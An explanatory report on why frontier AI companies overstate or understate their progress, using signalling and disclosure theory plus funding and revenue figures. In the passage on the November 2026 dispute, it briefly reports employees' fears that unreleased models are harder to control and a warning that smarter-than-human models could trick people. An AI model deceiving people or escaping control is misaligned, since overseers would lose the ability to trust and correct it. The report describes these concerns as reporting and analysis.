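# Why AI Companies Overstate or Understate Their Progress

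## Why outsiders depend on what AI companies say about their progress

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Each company tests its models before outsiders can and decides how much of the results to publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a study for the state's governor, describes these companies as having the fullest information about their models' capabilities and risks. Investors, customers, regulators and job applicants have to make decisions knowing much less.

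The companies have a financial stake in what those outsiders believe. A developer can raise capital more easily if investors expect its next model to be far better, but it may face new rules if regulators expect the model to be dangerous. Developers therefore sometimes have reason to overstate their progress and sometimes to understate it. In this report, overstating means claiming more capability or progress than the speaker's own evidence supports, and understating means claiming less, whether or not the speaker does so intentionally.

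### How a frontier model is made

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, divides development into stages. In the first and broadest stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but is not yet much use as an assistant. In post-training, the developer makes it useful by training it further on selected examples and applying reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. People judge the outputs for some tasks, but a computer can often check the answers in mathematics and programming.

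Developers can also use computing power after training, each time the model answers a question. Reasoning systems write out intermediate steps before they reply, and longer reasoning uses more computing power.

For about a decade, AI systems became more capable mainly because developers trained larger models on more data with more computing power. Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements have increasingly come from post-training and from using more computing power when models are run.

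"Pretraining gains are shrinking" is a claim about one stage of production, whereas "AI progress is stopping" means that the finished system has reached a plateau, where capability stops improving or improves much more slowly than before. The first claim can be true while the second is false, because post-training or longer reasoning may make up the difference. Pretraining may even keep contributing as much as before, because a developer that gets less from each extra dollar can spend more dollars, and the cost of developing leading models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. In late 2024, a number of press reports treated insiders' remarks about shrinking pretraining gains as news that AI progress was stopping.

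A delay in pretraining does not have to reflect a technical limit. The Brazilian business magazine Exame reported in *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) that Anthropic said in November 2026 it had postponed a stage of pretraining to strengthen safety.

### What only the developer knows

Unreleased models are the largest gap in outsiders' knowledge. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, point out that companies keep the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in-house for months before releasing them. OpenAI kept GPT-4 for six months, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). In August 2025, OpenAI was still months away from releasing a model that had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Companies use some of this time for testing, but they may also delay release for commercial reasons. Delaney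 and Acharya argue that a company whose model speeds up its own research has little reason to sell the same help to competitors.

In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, half of the 20 participants who answered clearly thought that companies would keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, and participants also named factors that work against secrecy, including the need for revenue, leaks, and a culture of boasting about capabilities. One participant described a middle course, in which a company trains a large base model, never releases it, and sells cheaper models trained on its outputs. Such a company's public products are a poor guide to how well its pretraining is going.

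*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a late 2026 story for the news site Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources. According to Exame's account of the story, employees described unreleased models that surpass everything on the market in mathematics, science and AI research and are harder to control. These models are separate from GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released a week earlier, so customers who tried Astra would have learned little about them. Because the sources are anonymous and the public cannot test the models, readers for now have to rely on the employees' word and the companies' partial replies.

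Failed training runs are even harder to see. A run that a company abandons leaves no product, published score or price, only a cost inside a much larger budget. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the attempt to see what went wrong, because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If a company does disclose that it stopped training, it also supplies the explanation. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI mentioned pauses in its internal training and a decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it attributed to the time it needed to meet its safety criteria. That explanation may well be complete, but outsiders cannot check it against the training records.

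Outsiders also depend on companies to disclose how they ran their tests, because the method can make a score too high or too low. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The companies published plenty of test results but gave limited insight into their methods, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. Overlap can inflate a score, because the answers may have been in the training data. Other conditions lower scores. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* describes cases in which a company did not give a model crucial tools, or in which the model stopped too early or formatted its answer wrongly, all problems that real users can fix. Getting a model to show what it can do is called elicitation, and the essay argues that outsiders cannot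 check it systematically from public information.

The last item is internal use, meaning how far a company's own staff rely on its models to build the next ones. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists facts that would help outsiders, such as the share of computing power that goes to internal models, how long those models work without human steering, and the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. It also explains that a company might prefer not to disclose these facts because the figures could reveal its strategy to rivals, and admitting that models work with little oversight could attract regulators.

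Some companies publish such facts by choice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI called the picture "still partial". The figures are more credible for being detailed and not especially flattering, but OpenAI was measuring its own research, and nobody outside the company can repeat the measurements.

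In the same month, according to *Sorge vor Kontrollverlust* (2026), a report in the German technology magazine t3n, OpenAI released internal measurements of its systems' progress, which companies mostly keep strictly secret. The measurements appeared in an article by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who was calling for a limit on the most powerful systems until reliable means of control exist. The public got new data, but from someone who was using it to argue for that limit.

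Some AI companies have stopped publishing information that they used to publish. The average score in Wan and colleagues' disclosure index also fell, from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The researchers rewrote the criteria and added companies between the two years, so part of the fall may be due to those changes.

### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can test a model once a company releases it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into an index of capability. On that index, the best open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Such comparisons are outsiders' strongest evidence about the pace of progress, but they cover only released models.

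Prices are public too. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* announced two cheaper models along with their prices. If the price of a given level of ability falls, the developer has probably become more efficient, although it may be selling below cost to win customers. Spending is a less direct sign of progress. Companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in infrastructure, which suggests that executives and their backers expect progress to continue, though they could be wrong.

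Outsiders can occasionally check an unreleased model's work without access to the model. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, which he had developed with a research version of Claude. Exame reports that the communities around Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs, and its library Mathlib said they had formally verified it. Formal verification can establish that a proof is correct, but outsiders can't learn from it how many other problems the model failed to solve or how it behaves elsewhere.

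### Who is speaking, and to whom

The reliability of a claim depends a good deal on who in or around the company makes it. A chief executive sees the whole business but often learns of research results second-hand, and has to address investors, recruits and governments with the same words. A researcher knows certain experiments first-hand but may know little about other teams' work. Sales staff talk to customers and need them to buy. Former employees can often speak more freely, though their knowledge becomes outdated and some still own shares or have joined a competitor. Investors mostly know what the company showed them, and they profit if others share their enthusiasm.

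Most of these groups took part in the dispute of November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that one researcher warned that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, and that other employees thought their executives were out of touch with the danger. Anthropic had listed existential risks to humanity in its prospectus, the disclosure document for buyers of its shares. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that developers train on, called such fears a distraction. A former member of OpenAI's safety staff called the company's safety culture broken. These people have different information, and nearly all of them have a stake in the dispute.

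One statement can also mean different things to different audiences. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced that GPT-6 Astra had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI said that a suitably equipped Astra could find new weaknesses in a wide range of well-defended computer systems and devise attacks on them without a human directing each step. This was a safety threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which a developer's own policy (or a law) requires stronger safeguards. A regulator would see a hazard in that announcement, and a customer who defends computer networks might see a reason to buy. Later that month, OpenAI's page for the two cheaper models called Astra "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world", a claim plainly meant for customers.

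### Motive and accuracy

Suppose a company's internal tests show that its new model completes 40 of 100 difficult tasks. If the company announces that the model completes 60, it is lying.

A company could truthfully announce that its model completes nine out of ten programming tasks and leave out the fields where the model did badly. Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* answers "Of course not" and accuses the leading developers of misleading consumers, journalists and one another. Its examples date from 2023 and 2024, but companies can still mislead in this way whenever they choose which results to publish.

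Or the chief executive may look at the 40 and sincerely expect 90 within a year. Such optimism is common among people who have staked their careers on a technology, and it is an overstatement if the evidence does not support it. Pessimism can be sincere too, as when a researcher whose own research has stalled concludes that the whole field has.

Finally, the company may benefit from reporting accurately, as when it announces 40, independent testers also find 40, and its valuation rises. Someone who hears only the announcement usually cannot tell which of these four cases it belongs to.

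A company can also mislead outsiders without saying anything, by not running tests that could reveal risks. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall draw on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to argue that companies may have incentives to prevent information about risks from being produced, as well as to conceal or distort it.

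Knowing who benefits from a claim doesn't settle whether it is true. If a company would announce a breakthrough whether or not it had one, the announcement alone should leave a listener's opinion roughly unchanged, and it gives no reason to believe the opposite. Formal models of disclosure make this point precise. Anthropic had a prospectus before investors and so had a strong motive to want a celebrated proof from Claude, but that motive has no bearing on whether the proof is correct, which checkers had to determine by reading it. The same applies to critics, since a competitor or supplier may profit from calling a claim hype and still be right.

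Knowing a company's motive helps readers decide what to check first. A company raising money is more likely to leave out its failures, while one facing a burdensome safety threshold is more likely to have tested too gently. In the table below, "up" means towards claims of greater capability or faster progress, and "down" means the reverse.

| Pressure | Usual direction | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Raising money | Up | Investors pay for expected growth |
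| Hiring researchers | Up | Recruits want to work on the leading models |
| Selling to customers | Up | Buyers compare what models can do |
| Competition between developers | **Both ways** | Boasting attracts attention; silence protects methods and plans |
| Regulation | **Both ways** | Modest claims attract fewer rules; alarming ones support rules the company wants |
| The company's own safety thresholds | Down | A high result brings costly safeguards or delay |
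| Liability | Down | Failed promises and known dangers can both lead to lawsuits |
| Selling shares to the public | **Both ways** | The company has to attract buyers and also warn them of risks |
| Employees' worries about safety | Up | A warning carries more weight if the model is powerful |
| Founding a lab with a different approach | Down, about the existing approach | The new lab needs a reason to exist |

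## When a self-interested claim carries information

Between 1973 and 1989, economists worked out most of the theory of what listeners can learn from a self-interested speaker, in papers about job applicants, shopkeepers and bond issuers. The theory applies equally well to a developer describing a model that nobody outside the company can try.

Most of these papers look for an equilibrium, a situation in which nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour. This gives a simple test for any claim, which is whether a speaker for whom it is false would want to make it if listeners believed it. If so, sensible listeners will stop believing it.

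### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make without expense or penalty and that listeners cannot check when they hear it, such as "our next model will be a big step forward". *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed cheap talk between a sender who knows the value of some quantity and a receiver who has to act on it. When their interests differ, the sender in equilibrium reveals only which of several ranges the value falls in. The closer their interests are, the more the receiver can learn. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected mistakes in the original proof, and the theorem still holds.

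Suppose a company's true progress lies anywhere from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. Investors want to estimate it accurately, and the company wants them to estimate 10 points too high. Investors can't trust exact figures, because a company at 50 would report 60. But they can rely on a choice between two words, "modest" for progress below 30 and "strong" for progress above it. They guess the middle of each range, which is 15 for "modest" and 65 for "strong". A company at 20 would like them to guess 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it does best to say "modest". A company at exactly 30 would like a guess of 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it has no reason to prefer either word, and this makes 30 the cutoff.

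Investors learn less from the flattering word than from the unflattering one because it covers a range more than twice as wide. Three different words could be credible if the company wanted to exaggerate by only 5 points, but investors could learn nothing from its words if it wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more. They would also learn nothing from a company that wants the highest possible valuation whatever the truth, because it would always say "strong".

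### Costly signals

A strong company may try to prove its strength by doing something expensive. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains that such an act is informative, and so counts as a costly signal, only if it would cost more for someone whose claim was false, enough to make it too expensive for them.

In Spence's example, an employer cannot tell two groups of workers apart. The less able produce 1 and the more able produce 2. Each unit of education costs a less able worker 1 in money and effort, and a more able worker 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone who meets an education requirement and 1 to everyone else. If the requirement is 1.5 units, a less able worker who met it would be left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 he gets without studying. A more able worker is left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so she studies. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the groups, even if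 the education teaches them nothing useful. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer still could not tell them apart.

A lavish launch event fails Spence's test because a company with a mediocre model can hold one too. Inviting independent testers to choose their own questions for an unreleased model is better evidence for a company's claims, because the results would hurt a company that had exaggerated. Likewise, a pause in training is evidence of a company's fears only if a company without those fears would have found the pause harder to justify.

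Signals can also be wasteful. Suppose three-quarters of Spence's workers are the more able kind. An employer who knew nothing about individuals would pay everyone the average, 1.75. With an education requirement of 1.5 units, the more able end up with 1.25 and the less able with 1, so both groups are worse off than if nobody had signalled. Developers could likewise all end up poorer by competing to impress investors with ever larger spending, although the investors would be better informed.

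### What listeners should infer from silence

When buyers can check a statement after the sale, they can also learn from a seller's choice not to make it. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) describes a seller who knows how many apples are in each of his boxes, which hold up to 100. He can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples and hold him to the label, but he can say as little as he likes. If he promises "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, she concludes that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number.

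Suppose that companies' scores on some test are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that investors assume a silent company has the average score, 50. Every company above 50 then publishes its score. The companies still silent now average 25, so those above 25 publish too, and so on until only the lowest scorers stay silent, because they have nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling.

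In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom proved a similar result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. The result depends on the buyer being able to tell when the salesman is withholding something, which Milgrom called an extreme assumption. This assumption is often false for AI companies, which need not disclose abandoned training runs or every test they ran. Investors who don't know a test result exists can hardly hold its absence against the company.

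Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few pieces of data. In equilibrium, the salesman shows the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one she saw. The same assumption is useful for reading launch announcements. If a developer publishes scores for ten of a hundred tests, a careful reader assumes that the model did no better against its rivals on the other ninety than on the weakest of the ten.

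Unravelling also stops early if the act of disclosing harms the firm. Robert Verrecchia showed in a 1983 paper, summarised in Zhu's lecture slides *Discretionary Disclosure* (2015), that a manager in this position releases information only if it is good enough to clear a threshold. Disclosure may harm an AI developer because detailed results help its competitors.

In the test score example, suppose that publishing costs a company the equivalent of 10 points. A company with a score of 20 nets 10 by publishing. If it stays silent, investors also value it at 10, the average of all companies between 0 and 20. It therefore does equally well either way, and every company below it stays silent. If publishing costs 25 points, every company below 50 stays silent. The silent group then includes some fairly good companies, and investors who treated silence as proof of failure would undervalue them.

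If a company doesn't report how well its model can break into computer systems, investors may suspect that the model has little skill at it. A regulator worried about cyberattacks has reason to suspect the opposite, because a high score is the result a company would most want to hide from a regulator.

### Speaking to investors and regulators at once

According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theories of communication either treat information as verifiable, so that speakers can withhold it but cannot lie, or follow Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk, in which speakers can lie without penalty. Companies are often in between, since they can lie but someone may expose them.

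The following numbers are illustrative. A company is either strong or weak. If people believe it is strong, it gains 10 from investors and loses 4 through stricter regulation. If it makes a false claim and someone exposes it, it loses 20 in legal penalties, customers and staff. A weak company that publicly claims to be strong therefore gains 10 − 4 = 6 if its audience believes it, and its expected loss is 20 times the chance of exposure. Lying is worthwhile if that chance is below 6/20, or 0.3. Above 0.3, weak companies do better to keep quiet, so investors can trust a claim to be strong.

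The claim can still carry some information when the chance of exposure is below 0.3. Suppose that half of all companies are strong, that the chance of exposure is 0.2, and that both investors and regulators react in proportion to how far they believe a claim. If half of the weak companies claim strength, two-thirds of the companies making the claim are strong. The claim is then worth two-thirds of 6, which is 4, the same as the expected penalty of 0.2 × 20. No weak company can gain by switching, so this is an equilibrium, and the claim raises listeners' belief that a company is strong from one-half to two-thirds. Once the chance of exposure is below 0.15, all the weak companies make the claim and listeners learn nothing.

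If companies can speak to each audience in private, a weak company can tell investors that it is strong without alarming regulators, so the lie is worth the full 10. A strong company can tell regulators that it is weak and save 4.

| False claim | Gain if believed | The lie pays if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|
| A weak company publicly claims strength | 10 − 4 = 6 | 0.3 |
| A weak company privately tells investors it is strong | 10 | 0.5 |
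| A strong company privately tells regulators it is weak | 4 | 0.2 |

If the chance that a lie is exposed is 0.4, investors can trust a public claim of strength but not a private one, because the prospect of stricter regulation makes lying in public less attractive. If the chance is 0.25, regulators would get the truth in a private meeting but not from a public statement, because a weak company would exaggerate in public to impress investors.

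A private lie is probably harder to expose, since fewer people hear it and there may be no record. If the chance of exposure is only 0.1 in private, every company will tell investors that it is strong and regulators that it is weak, and neither audience will learn anything. If investors and regulators compared the statements, they could tell that at least one was false.

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, worked out the general theory for talk that carries no penalty. In their terms, one audience disciplines the speaker's dealings with another if its presence makes him more honest, and subverts them if it makes him less honest. Two audiences can also discipline each other. For example, a firm wants the agencies that rate its bonds to believe its profits are high and its union to believe they are low. Neither would have reason to believe the firm in private, but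 a public statement may be credible because the firm is tempted to lie in opposite directions at once.

In their model, a speaker who would be honest with each audience separately would also be honest with both together. This depends on there being only two possible truths, such as strong and weak. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) allows three and finds cases in which a speaker can be credible in private but no public statement would be, so public statements are not always more reliable than private ones. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov), a laboratory experiment, found clear evidence that adding another audience changes communication between the speaker and the original listener. Subjects also passed on more information in games where the theory allows honest communication than in games where it does not.

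Farrell and Gibbons also explain why a speaker might prefer to say nothing to anyone. In their example, a boss has two candidates for one promotion. If both will stay in the hope of getting it, the boss can keep both by not revealing who is ahead. An AI company is in a similar position if, without new information, investors will fund it and regulators will leave it alone. With the numbers above, silence would be worth 10, while telling everyone the truth would be worth 6 to a strong company and 0 to a weak one, so both would rather keep quiet.

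### Announcing a product early

Customers and competitors also hear a company's claims. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) studies goods that become more valuable to each user as more people use compatible ones. People who already own the old product, its installed base, can keep a better one from succeeding, because whoever switches first bears much of the burden of being incompatible with everyone else.

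An early announcement can slow the growth of an existing product's installed base, because some customers who would have bought that product will wait for the new one. A company whose product is late can therefore use an announcement to hold off a rival whose product is ready. The delay may have lasting effects. Farrell and Klemperer explain in *Coordination and Lock-In* that markets of this kind are sensitive to chance events early on and later tip towards a single winner. Even if the announced product never appears, the rival does not recover the time it lost while customers waited.

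How well this works in AI depends on how easily customers can switch. Customers who can send the same requests to another company's model tomorrow have little reason to wait for anyone. A business that is about to rebuild its software around one developer's tools has more to lose from a wrong choice and will follow announcements more closely.

Customers can use Spence's test to judge an early announcement. An established developer that promises a much better model in three months may lose sales of its current one. If the new model doesn't exist, it gives up those sales for nothing. A newcomer with no products has no sales to lose, so its promise is weaker evidence that the model is coming.

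### How far a claim should change a listener's mind

To update her belief in a claim using Bayes' rule, a listener multiplies the odds she gave it before hearing it by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability that the speaker would make the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that he would make it if it were false.

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's progress has slowed down. The company will say "no slowdown" with probability 0.95 if there is none and with probability 0.80 if there is one. After hearing the denial, her belief that there is no slowdown should be

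(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.543,

or about 54%. The company has told her almost nothing, even though it would be telling the truth more often than not.

An admission is much stronger evidence. If the company always either denies or admits a slowdown, it admits one with probability 0.20 when the slowdown is real and 0.05 when it is not. The likelihood ratio is 4, so an admission raises a listener's belief in a slowdown from 50% to 80%, or from 20% to 50%. An admission is a statement against interest, a claim that would harm the speaker if people believed it. Such statements are informative because they are rare. A listener who starts at 50% would expect the company to make one only an eighth of the time.

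A claim is weaker evidence when the speaker profits from it. Suppose a researcher has started a venture that will attract more money if the established companies have slowed down. He would announce a slowdown with probability 0.8 if it were real and 0.6 if it were not. For a listener who starts at 50%, his announcement raises the probability of a slowdown only to 57%. If he declined to announce one, the listener's probability that there was no slowdown should rise from 50% to 67%, because silence would be against his interest. Listeners therefore need to know what the speaker stands to gain now, which may differ from what he stood to gain in his last job.

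In practice, listeners have to estimate these probabilities from past conduct, and will disagree about them. A company can make its denials more credible by being candid. If it were known to deny only half of its real slowdowns instead of 80%, its denial would raise belief to 66% instead of 54%.

Hearing the same claim from several people adds less evidence than it seems to, especially if they share a source. Three independent speakers, each as reliable as the company in the example, would together raise the probability that there is no slowdown to 63%, but three executives who had all read the same briefing would leave it close to 54%.

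### Where the models fail

The models assume that speakers know the truth. A chief executive who sincerely believes that his weak AI model is strong does not expect to be exposed, so the threat of a penalty will not stop him from saying so. He may also send an expensive signal, such as putting his own fortune into the company, from which investors can usefully infer that he is convinced, but not that he is right. Bayes' rule handles self-deception better because it requires only the probabilities that he would make the claim if the model were strong and if it were weak, whether or not he is sincere.

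The models also depend on listeners allowing for the speaker's motives. Grossman's buyer treats an unlabelled box as empty. If investors instead value every silent company at the average score of 50, and never revise that figure, companies below 50 can stay silent indefinitely. A company can also profit from an audience that is only partly naive. If investors who take claims at face value control half of the money, a boast may still be worth making even if all the others ignore it.

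Finally, the threat of exposure deters false claims only when a claim is precise enough to be proved false. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check easily, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. OpenAI's marketing line about Astra's intelligence and alignment resembles the doctor's claim, because there is no agreed way to measure either quality. In the example with investors and regulators, such a claim would almost never be exposed, so weak companies would make it as readily as strong ones. A forecast with a distant date has much the same weakness, because the company may have raised and spent the money before anyone can show that the forecast was wrong.

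When a product's qualities are too hard to describe or verify, Grossman's remedy is a warranty against an event that everyone can observe, such as a car breaking down. An AI developer could likewise promise refunds whenever its agent fails to finish a specified kind of task. If the developer claimed that its agent was reliable but refused to make any such promise, customers would have reason to doubt the claim.

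## Raising money and hiring researchers

A frontier developer has to commit to paying for computing power before it knows whether customers will pay for the results. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains that Anthropic must book much of its capacity years in advance, without knowing how much its customers will use. Anthropic signs these contracts expecting future models to be good enough to earn the money. If revenue falls short, it has to ask investors for the difference, and they will pay only if they also expect the next models to be much better.

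### Why fixed computing costs encourage optimism

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has revenue of $10 billion and must start paying $20 billion a year for computing power in two years' time. If its models keep improving quickly, its revenue will by then be $40 billion. If they don't, it will be $15 billion. Investors value the company at ten times that future revenue, which is either $400 billion or $150 billion. While they think fast improvement is 80% likely, they value it at

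0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 150 = $350 billion,

and the owners can raise $25 billion by selling 7.1% of the company. If the chief executive admits to a slowdown and investors lower the probability to 40%, the value drops to $250 billion and the same money costs the owners 10%.

The slowdown also means the company must raise more money, because its $15 billion of revenue does not cover its $20 billion computing bill. The company therefore needs investors' money most when it has the worst news for them.

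This pressure is greater when the company can't cancel its contracts. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion of computing contracts in Anthropic's filing. Anthropic has to pay 70% of that, or about $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives revenue of $35 billion for the twelve months to September 2026. Even if Anthropic could spread the $441 billion evenly over ten years, it would owe $44 billion a year, which is more than that revenue. However, it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

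Some contracts are more flexible. The investment firm InterCapital describes one under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice. A company with contracts like that can cut its costs in a slowdown.

Investors have good reason to care about model quality because it seems to affect sales within months. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, which relies on one unnamed source, reports that OpenAI's growth recovered as demand for its newer models and business products increased. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the same quarter partly to customers' dislike of several of its models.

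Large commitments are also a costly signal in Spence's sense. Fixed payments of $441 billion would alarm executives who privately expected a slowdown more than those who expected rapid growth. The signal is weaker than the sum suggests, because investors and suppliers would bear much of the loss if the company failed. A contract is evidence of what executives believed when they signed it, but it also gives them a reason to sound optimistic afterward, even if their evidence changes.

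Fixed payments also make it more expensive to slow down voluntarily. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on the day its shares began trading to take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing models. Making the promise cost Anthropic nothing, and even a long delay in training would cost less than it seems to, because the company could use the idle chips to serve customers.

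### What the companies are worth, and where the figures come from

Anthropic's figures are the most reliable because the company has filed a prospectus and its shares trade on an exchange. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports the terms of its November 2026 share sale, and *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (Inquisitr, 2026) gives the valuation from its last private round.

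OpenAI is still private. The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its March round but had not published a statement about its November one. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* cites CNBC's unnamed sources for the size of the November round.

SpaceX became a frontier developer by merging with xAI, which makes the Grok models. Its valuation also covers its rocket and satellite businesses. Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO* gives the terms of its share sale, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports its deal to lease chips.

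| Developer | Valuation | Money raised | Computing commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $965 billion in May 2026 (private round); $1.5 trillion in November (offer price); about $2 trillion the next day (market price) | $65 billion in May; $81.3 billion in November, including shares sold by its founders | $630 billion (filing); up to $807 billion (New York Times tally, partly conditional) |
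| OpenAI | $852 billion in March 2026 (company statement); $1.25 trillion in November (unnamed sources) | $122 billion (company statement); $15 billion (unnamed sources) | About $1.4 trillion over eight years (chief executive's statement, November 2025) |
| SpaceX | $1.77 trillion in June 2026 (offer price) | $75 billion, later $86 billion | $40 billion lease of chips and servers (press report) |

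OpenAI's commitments are the hardest of these figures to interpret. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the $1.4 trillion figure in a social media post. Three months later, CNBC reported that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing power by 2030. The two figures cover different periods and may not count the same things.

### Run rates and booked revenue

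Young technology companies often report their revenue as a run rate, usually one month's revenue multiplied by 12. A growing company's run rate is higher than the revenue it has booked over the past year. For example, a company that has $1 million in revenue in January and grows by 20% a month will have $7.4 million in revenue in December. Its run rate will be $89 million, but its booked revenue for the year will be $40 million.

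Anthropic put its run rate at about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that the company's filing shows booked revenue of $4.59 billion for that year. Both figures can be correct, but an investor who mistook the first for the second would have thought Anthropic's revenue was about twice what it was. The run rate was still far too low as a forecast for 2026, since Anthropic booked $16.3 billion in the first half alone.

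A run rate can also become inaccurate as people pass it on. In late September 2026, news organisations reported that OpenAI's run rate was close to $70 billion. In October the company told investors that it had been almost $50 billion. Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026), a Reuters report based on one unnamed source, attributes the higher figure to what OpenAI had indicated at an investor event. Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* instead attributes it to a miscalculation by investors. They had estimated OpenAI's August run rate at $40 billion using Anthropic's method, which includes sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI's method excludes those sales. When they heard that revenue had grown by 70%, they applied that increase to their estimate.

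OpenAI's quarterly results do not fit the higher figure. The company had revenue of $10 billion from July to September, according to documents described in Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. A September run rate of $70 billion, calculated by OpenAI's own method, would mean sales of $5.8 billion that month. That would leave only $4.2 billion for July and August combined, a slower pace than in the previous quarter.

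The mistaken figure circulated while OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. OpenAI later cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) links the cut to wider doubts about spending on AI infrastructure, so the correction may have had little to do with the lower target.

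### Do claims about AI raise money?

The research on this question is thin and mostly concerns companies much smaller than OpenAI. In 2019 MMC Ventures, a London investment firm, reviewed 2,830 European start-ups classed as AI companies. For 40% of them, it found no evidence that AI was important to their products. It also reported that AI start-ups attracted 15% to 50% more funding than other technology start-ups. This comparison cannot show that the label attracted the money, because the AI start-ups may have had better prospects or higher costs. In many cases, the label came from outside databases.

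An older study of internet companies has a stronger design because it follows the same companies before and after a name change. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001) examined 95 companies that adopted internet-style names in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement, their shares gained about 74% more than expected from the market's movement, and companies with little internet business gained too. The effect was large, but it came from small companies during a stock-market bubble.

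Neither study measures how much a frontier developer gains by claiming faster progress. The market's reaction to OpenAI's corrected run rate is a little more direct as evidence. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus* reports that two funds that hold chip companies' shares fell by 2% to 3% that day. If the correction caused the fall, investors were treating one developer's sales as evidence about demand for AI in general. But this was a single day, and the claim was about revenue rather than capability.

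Claims about the whole field may matter more to large investors than claims about who leads it. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* predicts that most institutional investors will buy shares in all the big AI companies, although "momentum matters at the margins". An investor who owns all of them loses little when one overtakes another, but would lose a lot if AI progress stopped.

### What discourages exaggeration

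A developer that exaggerates in one funding round may have more trouble raising money in the next. Investors who considered OpenAI in November 2026 could compare its results with whatever it had promised in March. But a company that will run out of money without the current round has little reason to worry about later ones. Heavy fixed costs can therefore make exaggeration more tempting and also weaken the main reason to avoid it.

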